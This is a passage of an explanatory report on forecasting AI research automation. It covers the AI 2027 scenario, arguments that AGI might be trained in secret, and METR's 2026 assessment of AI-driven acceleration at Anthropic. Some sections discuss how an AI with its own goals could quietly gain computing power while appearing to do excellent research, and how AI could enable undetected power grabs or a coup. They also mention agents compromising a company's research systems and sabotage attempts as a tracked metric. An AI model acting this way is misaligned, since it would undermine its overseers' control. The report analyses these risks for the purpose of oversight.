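Factories follow within about a year. At first, displaced office workers build them while Agent-5 gives detailed instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses, much like Davidson and Hadshar's stage of directed labour. By the end of 2028, the zones are making a million robots a month, 20 times the rate at which factories worldwide installed industrial robots in 2025. That is also more than Denain and Rivière thought plausible for humanoids two years later, though they assumed human managers. In the scenario, an autonomous robot economy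 doubles in about a year. This is close to Forethought's estimate, but the two aren't independent, because Kokotajlo and colleagues refer readers to Forethought for the reasoning.

In the AI 2027 scenario, most of the US government learns about Agent-4 when the public does, and Congress has to send subpoenas to find out more. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see models before "deployment", but OpenBrain interprets that as public release, so the institute sees nothing. Chinese spies know about Agent-2 from the start.

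OpenBrain makes a great deal of progress during these delays, even though they are short. The public gets Agent-3-mini four months after OpenBrain builds Agent-3. With the multiplier between 4 and 10, the company makes 16 to 40 months of ordinary progress on algorithms in that time. The leak about Agent-4 comes about a month after the model appears, but at a multiplier of 50, the company makes more than four years of ordinary progress in that month. Such a pace could not last long, because the possible improvements would start to run out.

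### How the dates have moved

Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI that matches people at everything, but their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. The medians can be later than the most likely year because AI might arrive decades after 2027 but only a year or two before it, so more than half of the probability falls after 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing.

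The individual months deserve even less weight. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Eli Lifland said the numerical forecasts of when AI would take off mainly explained the team's reasoning after the fact, because changing the story's dates would have required a lot of rewriting. In the scenario, AI takes about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming every human at everything. The team thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

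Since then, the forecasts have moved later and then earlier again. They now focus on the "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Kokotajlo leads, moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo (2026) attributed the change mainly to faster progress in coding. He had thought that the length of the coding tasks AI could complete was doubling every five and a half months, but it was doubling about every four.

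In its next update, AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again. It described a simple version of its model, which starts from how much AI speeds up coding at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated a twofold speed-up in mid-2026 and guessed that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. He assumed that the speed-up minus 1 would double every five months.

Months left = doubling time × log₂[(20 − 1) ÷ (current speed-up − 1)] = 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21

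That gives a date of about spring 2028. If the current speed-up is fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, and the doubling time is 3.5 months, only about nine months are left. If the speed-up is 1.04-fold, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest possible figure, the wait is almost four years. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about how much AI already helps inside a few companies, which outsiders learn largely from those companies' own surveys.

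The same update found that AI was progressing 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. The scenario was largely right about coding in early 2026 but wrong about China, where there was no sign that the government had merged the country's AI projects. Its biggest error was about public attention to AI, which hadn't grown on the survey measure the group had chosen.

By November 2026, Kokotajlo considered it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, which is close to the scenario's original date. His group's forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, so a pause or a new law could delay automation without proving them wrong. The scenario's schedule for factories looks much harder to meet. If its robots were humanoids, production would have to grow about 200-fold in two years from the roughly 60,000 that manufacturers may ship in 2026.

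### Kokotajlo's argument about secrecy

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025), Kokotajlo argued that the first company to build AGI (artificial general intelligence) would hide it for months. By AGI he meant AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He guessed that the gap between having a system internally and releasing it was already about three to nine months, and predicted that companies would try to lengthen it while they used the hidden AGI to build more powerful systems.

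Part of his argument is that the more people a project needs, the sooner one of them tells a journalist. He mentions two projects that Google failed to keep quiet in 2018, Dragonfly (a censored search engine for China) and Maven (a Pentagon contract). A company whose AI does the research needs far fewer people than those projects did, and it can also do without the ones it doesn't trust. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain pushes out staff who sympathise with AI safety because they might leak, and losing them hardly slows it down.

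He also thinks company leaders would want to hide what they had, for fear of a public backlash, rivals who might race harder, and governments that might shut them down. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, hid its work from Congress partly for fear of losing its funding. Soviet spies found out anyway, and Kokotajlo notes that Stalin knew more about the project than Congress did. He expects the same with AI, so secrecy would mostly keep information from the public, allied governments and independent scientists.

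He expects companies to make an exception for the White House. A company that hid its AI from the President would risk a shutdown if an employee exposed it, but if the President already knew, he might see the employee as a traitor. AXRP's interview with Lifland gives a less sinister version, in which companies want a good relationship with the government and don't want it to discover later that they had hidden something.

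Kokotajlo used to worry that openness would speed up the race, but he now thinks rivals will go as fast as they can anyway. Under secrecy, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the most powerful AI in the world was safe, and even fewer would decide whether to believe them.

Kokotajlo concedes one weakness in the argument, which is that a company couldn't train AGI in secret if the AGI had to learn from millions of customers. In 2025, Patel expected AI to learn on the job in a similar way. He now finds training on games and simulated tasks more promising, and that would be much easier to hide.

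### How long companies have held models back

There is little evidence about how long AI companies have models internally before releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the known cases. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, which imitates voices, in late 2022 but, out of caution, did not make it public until early 2024. An Anthropic employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

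The gap between internal use and announcement was shorter for a more recent model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff started using it on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company introduced it on 7 April, according to AI Futures Project.

Kokotajlo's figure of three to nine months fits most of the older cases but is too long for Mythos Preview. The sample is biased, because it includes only gaps that companies and their employees later chose to reveal. Internal use also begins some time after an ability first appears in training, so the true gaps are probably somewhat longer than these dates suggest.

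Even so, a gap of six weeks in 2026 may matter more than a gap of six months did in 2022. If AI has already doubled the pace of research, researchers make three months of ordinary progress in six weeks, and they will make more if research accelerates further.

### Further motives, and the need for money

Customers may also become less important. A chip that is serving customers can't run an automated researcher. While AI helps only modestly with research, selling it is the better use of the chips. But if a thousand more automated researchers could produce a much better model within months, a company might prefer to keep the chips for itself.

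A government that expects superintelligence to decide the next war would probably want the project to be secret, as most large military projects are. A company that feared nationalisation might hide its progress from its own government. Better security would also tend to increase secrecy, since a model that can do AI research is worth stealing and every person who knows about it is a risk.

An AI workforce might be good at keeping secrets. AIs that do research never leave work, and a company can record everything they write and erase their memories afterwards. It could also move its human researchers to harmless projects to avoid layoffs that people would notice. But this assumes that the AIs do what the company wants. OpenAI's agents compromised its own research systems in the summer of 2026, so an AI workforce could also leak the company's secrets.

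The strongest objection to secret automation is that a company needs money, and investors like to see users and revenue. Suppose a secret intelligence explosion cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. Private investors have paid for projects near the lower end of that range, such as the Channel Tunnel, which cost about $21 billion in today's money, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in 2025. But those investors knew what they were funding, so a company would have to tell at least some of its backers about the project or earn the money some other way.

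A company that keeps its best model secret could still earn much of its revenue by selling older or smaller ones. In AI 2027, OpenBrain does this with Agent-3-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-3 and still beats everything its rivals sell. A company could also offer its best model to a few customers, such as trading firms, who would pay a great deal for it and keep quiet about it.

Competition makes it harder to hold back a model when rivals are close. If another company will release an equally good model in three months, the delay loses customers and conceals little. A secret lead is also worth less if cheap models are good enough for most work. Both arguments are weaker if automated research makes the leader's advantage grow. A company two years ahead could sell a year-old model and still have the best product on the market.

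So far, AI companies have usually rushed to release their best models. In 2026, OpenAI also published figures on how much of its research is done by agents, and Anthropic let METR inspect its work. This is evidence that AI companies are not naturally secretive, but in this period boasting helped them attract staff, investors and customers. A company whose AI did most of the research would need fewer staff and might have much more to fear from regulators, so its past behaviour is only a limited guide to how open it would be.

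### Undetected accumulation of power

Stix and colleagues worry about what a company could do with a secret lead. Until now, outsiders have been able to follow AI progress partly because it required more and more hardware. In a software explosion on chips that a company already owned, they would see no unusual construction or purchases.

Stix and colleagues give an example in which algorithms become three times more efficient each year, until AI systems take over the research and raise this to nine times. A ninefold gain equals two threefold gains in a row, so the company now makes a normal year's progress in six months, which is a multiplier of 2 in the terms of *AI 2027*. Each better model then replaces the one doing the research. Stix and colleagues think that capabilities could become very advanced before anyone outside the company noticed.

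The company might then have more skilled labour than any rival in any industry, along with abilities that mostly states have today, such as intelligence analysis and advanced cyberattacks. Regulators would be too slow to respond, and strikes would not work against a company that needed few people. Stix and colleagues also describe how a few executives could attempt a coup. A traditional coup needs many people to carry out orders, any of whom can refuse or reveal the plan, but an AI could do much of their work. Power might also build up without anyone planning it, if a government came to rely on the company's AI for decisions that officials could no longer make alone.

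Even the people in charge might not notice if an AI with goals of its own gained control of computing power and influenced the design of its successors, since it could appear to be doing excellent research. Stix and colleagues suspect that internal models may face fewer restrictions and less testing than released ones, though they acknowledge there is almost no public evidence either way.

Their case is most convincing for power that a company has but hasn't used, because other people would usually notice if the company used it. A company that took over one industry after another would alarm its competitors, and victims of a cyberattack would know that something had happened, even if they couldn't tell who was responsible. A coup is the worrying exception, because the public might find out only once it had succeeded.

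### What would leak

Outsiders would want to know what the AI can do, how fast research is moving, and whether that speed comes from AI, people or extra chips. Few of the clues that reach them answer more than one of these questions.

| Signal | Capability | Speed | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power use | No | No | No |
| Chip purchases | No | No | Can help to rule out extra chips |
| Hiring | No | No | Weak hint |
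| Revenue | Released models only | Weakly and late | No |
| Departures and leaks | Yes, with documents | Yes, with documents | Yes, with documents |
| Results from unreleased models | Yes, in the fields covered | Only if there are several sets over time | No |

Data centres are easy to find, and their electricity use gives a fair idea of how much computing a company can do, but not of what the computers are doing. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's AI coders run on 6% of its computing power in June 2027. If a company drew 6 gigawatts, OpenBrain's figure for 2026, the coders would use about 0.36 gigawatts. The company could double the number of coders by serving fewer customers, without changing its total electricity use.

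Outsiders can learn more from a company's chip purchases when it also releases a new model. If the model was a much bigger advance than usual but the company had bought no more chips than usual, better software would be the likely explanation. Outsiders still wouldn't know whether people or AI had improved the software, and they couldn't make the comparison at all if the company didn't release the model.

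In principle, an analyst could estimate how many chips a company needs to serve its customers and ask what the rest are for. This would be difficult because companies keep finding ways to run their models on fewer chips, and they already use many chips for experiments.

If a company stopped hiring researchers while its models kept improving, AI might be doing the research, or the company might be short of money or prefer a smaller team. A company that wanted to avoid suspicion could keep advertising jobs and put the new staff on other projects.

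Revenue tracks capability more closely than one might expect. AI Futures Project found that the leading AI developer's yearly revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a doubling of revenue corresponds to about 4.5 points. But revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips serve customers, and a model kept secret earns little or nothing. If a company moved its chips from customers to research, its revenue might stop growing just as its research sped up.

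A departing employee could reveal how capable the AI is, how fast it is improving and why, but after years of exaggerated claims about AI, many people would not believe it. Somebody who just announced that an intelligence explosion had started would sound like an enthusiast or an attention-seeker. Records of the AI's research or a large collection of internal messages would be much more convincing, but taking them is riskier and may be illegal. A company could also spread false rumours of breakthroughs so that people ignored the real one. In *AI 2027*, the leak works because the memo contains test results and somebody was frightened enough to send it.

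Companies also sometimes reveal what their unreleased models can do on purpose. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that on 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly one in 11. The manuscripts are strong evidence of capability because mathematicians can check the proofs, and they showed outsiders what the model could do in mathematics before the public could use it.

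The manuscripts reveal much less about how fast AI is improving and why. They don't show when the model first became able to solve such problems, or whether AI helped build it. Several sets of results over a year would show how quickly mathematical ability was improving, but OpenAI would still choose what to publish and when.

Outsiders can also judge the speed of a company's AI research from its new releases. Suppose a company releases a model every six months and its research becomes four times as fast. Each release would contain two years of progress at the old pace. Staff would see steady improvement, which would reach the public in sudden jumps, up to six months late. If the company kept its best work for internal use, the jumps would be smaller and people might conclude that progress was normal.

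### What could stay hidden

A company could most easily hide how fast its research was progressing and why. It could release good models, publish impressive results and expand its data centres without revealing that AI now did most of the research or that the work was going ten times faster. Capability would be harder to hide for long, because companies gain from showing it off and rivals a few months behind would show what was possible. But if research was accelerating, a hidden model could still be far ahead of anything the public had seen.

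Nobody could hide an industrial explosion for long. Even a secretive government would need huge sites and suppliers in many countries to make a million robots a month. Outsiders might underestimate the early stages, when AI directs people or improves the software of existing machines, but not the rapid doubling of robots and factories that Forethought describes.

Factories are therefore a reliable sign of automation, but a late one if research is automated first. In *AI 2027*, the special zones appear only in 2028, after AI has taken over research and become superintelligent. Outsiders would need information from inside the companies to know about automated research while it was happening.

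## METR's inspection of Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic invited METR to study its records and estimate how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, found that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This is better evidence than a company's own announcement, but the public can check only a small part of it.

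### What METR could see

METR calls the study a high-access assessment, which means that an outside evaluator uses a company's non-public data and interviews its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work lasted from 12 August to 29 October. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, so the inspection took about half a person-year of labour. The team held about 15 interviews, examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use, and saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

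METR worked from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests but gave METR more than it had expected. METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions.

METR had much less evidence to work with in its earlier checks on Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report cited a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing. It also left out the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI fully automated it. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, relying mainly on a questionnaire, one interview and scores on 212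 benchmarks, all supplied by Anthropic. METR ran only a few tests of its own.

The terms for publishing improved too. Anthropic could veto publication of a review released in October, though it made no redactions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). For the November assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether the findings depended on the removed information.

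METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse the data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. Evidence of rapid progress might attract investors but also regulators, so it is hard to tell which result the company would have preferred.

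### Twice the earlier pace

METR measured the acceleration with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, by comparing how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It dated public models from their release and unreleased models from the day most Anthropic employees could start using them.

Acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

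Anthropic's recent progress was estimated to be 1.9 times as fast as its earlier progress, though the estimate varies a good deal with the method. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), who redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent pace at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
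| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.1, Anthropic would hardly have accelerated. METR says the 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The ratio is sensitive to the earlier pace. With a recent pace of 29 points a year, it would fall from 1.9 to 1.4 if the earlier pace had been 21 points instead of 15.

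Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated, meaning the best models answer nearly every question correctly. When two models score 98% and 99%, the difference could reflect a real improvement or a few badly written questions. METR has similar trouble measuring public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published two weeks after the assessment, found that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

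### What outsiders had missed

Anthropic's internal models continue the steeper trend that followed its jump with the Mythos models, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement). Mowshowitz therefore considers it untenable to argue that Anthropic made one big jump and otherwise kept to its old pace. Before METR's assessment, someone who looked only at public models could argue this, and Mowshowitz, though always sceptical of the argument, considers it valid on the public data. Adding the internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in a document Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to about 1.9.

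A single jump can look at first like a steeper line, but it implies less progress in later years. Suppose Anthropic usually gained 15 points a year and a single breakthrough added 14 more. It would gain 29 points that year, as if its pace had nearly doubled, but only 15 the next year. An outsider would need to see several more models to tell the two apart, and by November 2026 some of those models existed only inside Anthropic.

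Progress may have both jumped at Mythos and sped up afterwards. dprkay found that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one matched the data quite well. dprkay also noticed that two internal models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, shared dates with public models and scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, a lead of about three weeks at 29 points a year. Anthropic had disclosed Model 2 in August and had no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

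On this evidence, Anthropic was not hiding a model far more capable than any the public had seen. Outsiders mostly lacked enough data points to see that the faster pace had lasted. Small differences in scores can also hide large differences in how people use a model. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks companies use their own AIs with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does.

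Some signs of acceleration were already public. Six weeks before the assessment, Anthropic estimated a speed-up factor of at least 1.5 in its published documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks they, like Patel and Christiano, should have heeded the companies' warnings. But the companies had products and shares to sell, so outsiders had some reason to wait for an independent check.

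### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. If so, the pace without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the earlier pace instead of 1.9 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. But it considers the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025.

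METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. However, researchers described "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions might come soon. OpenAI's records show something similar, with agents doing much of the work while people choose what to do.

Cotra tried to work out how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if METR is right. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Her starting point is that capability depends on both software and training computation. If training computation keeps growing at its usual rate, software has to more than double its pace for overall progress to double. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth figures imply that computation provides about 40% of the usual progress and software about 60%. To double the total,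 software would have to provide 160% of the old total:

160% ÷ 60% ≈ 2.7 times its usual pace

Cotra gets 2.5 to 3 from similar reasoning, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. She then assumes that research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

Pace of software progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If the computing power for experiments is no higher than it would have been anyway, tripling the pace requires nine times as much labour, and doubling it requires four times as much. Researchers also use up the easy improvements faster, so they need more and more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's research labour about ten times as productive, as if its researchers had ten days for every day that passed. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar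 figure of about 12, but METR's previous research found that people are poor at estimating such effects.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about experiments. A company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a slightly different formula, which Greenblatt had proposed:

Pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45

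Without extra chips for experiments, labour would have to become about six times as productive for software to improve 2.7 times as fast. If chips for experiments increased by the same factor as labour, 2.7 times as much of each would be enough, and labour would account for 55% of the acceleration. Multiplying that by METR's 80% puts AI's share at about 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that it is under half.

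AI may have caused the rest indirectly, by making more experiments worthwhile. The acceleration would then depend on Anthropic continuing to find more chips, and a government could slow it by limiting the computing power that companies use for research. Halfway through the inspection, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on this. The result might have helped settle how much the extra chips mattered.

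The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. The best public scores across the industry started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Most of this acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's pace did not change in this way until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Anthropic may simply have gotten the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were not good enough at the time.

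nostalgebraist's explanation fits METR's belief that other factors helped at the start. It could also explain why the faster pace lasted, since OpenAI's scores kept rising along their steeper line after the 2024 change. The public data can't rule this out. METR's reasons for believing that AI is now the main cause might be able to, but Anthropic redacted them.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

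Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it contained confidential details that could help competitors progress faster. The redacted material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. METR had trouble even describing some of the redactions without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

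Anthropic's reason is plausible, because rivals could learn a great deal from knowing which parts of training had improved most, even without knowing the methods. It is less convincing when applied to a single figure for the overall pace of algorithmic progress, which would give competitors little to copy but would help outsiders judge whether AI research was accelerating.

The redactions matter most for predicting what happens next. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't examine this finding because Anthropic removed the analysis behind it. The hidden evidence may not be conclusive, since METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

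The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising a company's redactions. It criticised the redactions anyway, which is a good sign, but an evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason to soften its criticism.

### The August statement and the private report

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company also disclosed that Claude was writing a large majority of the code added to its production systems.

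The private version was less definite, as Brinsa describes. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

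The public statement wasn't false, since 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic had reasons to think the true figure was lower. But readers could not have known how close the estimate was to 2. If the public version had included the central estimate and Anthropic's reasons for thinking it might be too high or too low, outsiders could have learned in August much of what they learned in November.

The difference matters because a factor of 2 is especially important in Anthropic's safety policy. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) alongside the assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public heard this nearly four months later. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic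 would have made about seven months of ordinary progress in that time.

Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" has two conditions, as Cotra describes it. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. In early November, Anthropic warned in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic apparently already had.

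Her reading is reasonable, though the public evidence doesn't settle it. METR's 1.9 is slightly below 2, and the comparison with all developers gives only 1.4. METR also measured the earlier pace over 19 months, while the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher. But a company only has to expect to reach a factor of 2, and one at 1.9 with no obvious bottleneck would find it hard to deny that it expected to. The condition on causes also requires only that AI's role be plausible. If Tadepalli is right about the chips, however, Anthropic could argue that computing power accounts for much of the faster pace.

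### Extrapolating from one year

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She considers METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz reads it similarly, saying it puts AI development several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule and perhaps less than a year from full recursive self-improvement. He also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's own automation figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

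These extrapolations depend on the pace continuing to rise, which METR's main measurement doesn't establish. A straight line twice as steep as before means that progress is faster, not that it keeps accelerating. Cotra would reply that AI's help must already be growing, because researchers need more of it every month just to stay on the steeper line. That follows if ideas are getting harder to find and other inputs haven't made up the difference. AI's help would have to grow faster still for the line to bend upwards again, and one year of scores is too little to tell whether it will.

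Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that the benchmarks describe real research at all. Naam compared extrapolations from benchmark scores with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Each gave an estimate of the longest task, measured by the time a person would take, that AI could complete 80% of the time. The extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's records implied and 41 times as long as Google's.

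If benchmarks always overstated AI's abilities 33-fold, METR could still be right that AI is improving twice as fast as before, because it compared two rates of progress on the same index. But Naam also finds that the overstatement is growing. From June to October, the tasks in OpenAI's records lengthened much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. If the same is true at Anthropic, its models may be improving twice as fast on tests while their usefulness in messy projects rises more slowly.

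METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks with clear criteria for success, and is uncertain how this connects to broader abilities. Its assessment therefore supports the forecast that AI will speed up AI research early, but it is weak evidence that AI will soon be able to take over the whole job. It is even weaker evidence about when the automation of robotics and factory work will follow.

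The assessment also covers only one company. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI in 2026, but they tested how well the company monitored its internal agents, not how fast its research was moving. Outsiders have no comparable estimate for OpenAI or Google, and they have one for Anthropic only because it agreed to an inspection.

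## Proposed indicators and disclosure rules

Several groups have proposed figures that AI companies could report regularly, so that outsiders would not have to wait for an inspection like METR's. Lawmakers have proposed requiring some disclosure. The proposals differ in how much outsiders would learn and whether they would learn it in time to act.

### GovAI's metrics and the oversight gap

In March 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper by Chan, Padarath and colleagues for the research organisation GovAI, proposed 14 metrics to track how much AI research is done by AI, how fast AI is improving, and whether people can still oversee the work. Oversight here means understanding the research and using that understanding to control it, for example by checking AI-written code for errors.

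Oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Suppose a company's staff should review 1,000 code changes each week but review only 900, leaving a gap of 100. If agents raise the number of changes to 5,000 and the staff use better tools to review 3,000, they review over three times as many as before, but the gap grows to 2,000. Automation could also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed records of their work and a company can monitor them constantly, which human staff would not accept.

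The table covers the metrics that bear most on whether outsiders could see automation happen.

| Metric | What it measures | Who holds the data | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of computing power | Shares for training, experiments, internal agents and customers | AI companies; outsiders can make rough estimates | Companies may sort uses differently, and efficient agents need fewer chips |
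| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Company accountants | Rises if chips cost more |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on research, directing AI and checking its work | Companies that install tracking software | Misses thinking away from the screen |
| Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers | Companies; partly visible on LinkedIn | May rise until just before full automation |
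| Major decisions | AI's role in choices such as launching a training run | Companies that survey their staff | Staff may understate AI's role |
| Defects | Share of AI's code and analyses with faults | Companies that label AI's work | Reviewers may miss AI's mistakes |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Companies that monitor their agents | Misses the best-hidden attempts |
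| Tests of research skill | Scores on tasks such as reproducing a paper | Anyone with access to the model | Real research is messier |

A company's capital share could rise even if AI has taken over no new work. A company that spends $900 million on computing for research and $100 million on staff has a capital share of 90%. If it doubles its computing budget to train a larger model, the share rises to about 95%. Headcount could also mislead, because it could rise while AI is taking over more work. People become more valuable when AI does everything except their part of the job, so a company might hire more researchers shortly before it stops needing them.

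Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. They also warn that most of the metrics measure automation that has already happened. If AI did everything except choose the direction of research, people could still be slowing the whole process. Automating that last task might greatly accelerate progress but barely change the metrics.

Nearly all the metrics cover only AI research. The exception, mentioned in a footnote, is a broader version of capital share that would measure how far a process could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. It would cover mines and power plants, much like the supply-chain map Cotra wants.

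Anthropic has begun to publish such figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power. The public has only Anthropic's own figures for computing power, because the company dropped that part of METR's inspection.

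### Why more data might not settle the dispute

Even accurate figures might not tell outsiders what will happen next. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop held in July 2025 by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but disagreed widely about how likely it was. They often talked past each other because they had different models of how research works.

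Suppose a company reports that AI now does 80% of its research work. The models in the CSET report would lead people to expect quite different things:

- **Explosion:** faster research soon automates the other 20%, and progress keeps accelerating.
- **Fizzle:** AI takes over more of the work, but further improvements become so hard to find that progress levels off.
- **Amdahl's law:** the 20% that people still do limits the speed of the whole.
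- **Expanding pie:** research keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

Amdahl's law comes from computer science, and the limit is easy to calculate:

Speed-up = 1 ÷ (share done by people + share done by AI ÷ AI's speed)

If AI does 80% of the work 100 times as fast as people did, research becomes 4.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, research would be only five times as fast. Someone who expects an explosion would accept this arithmetic but expect the share of work left to people to fall below 20%.

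People on both sides can also explain away unwelcome evidence. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics could blame a lack of general intelligence, and others poor software that developers would soon fix. When AI takes over more tasks, sceptics can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check.

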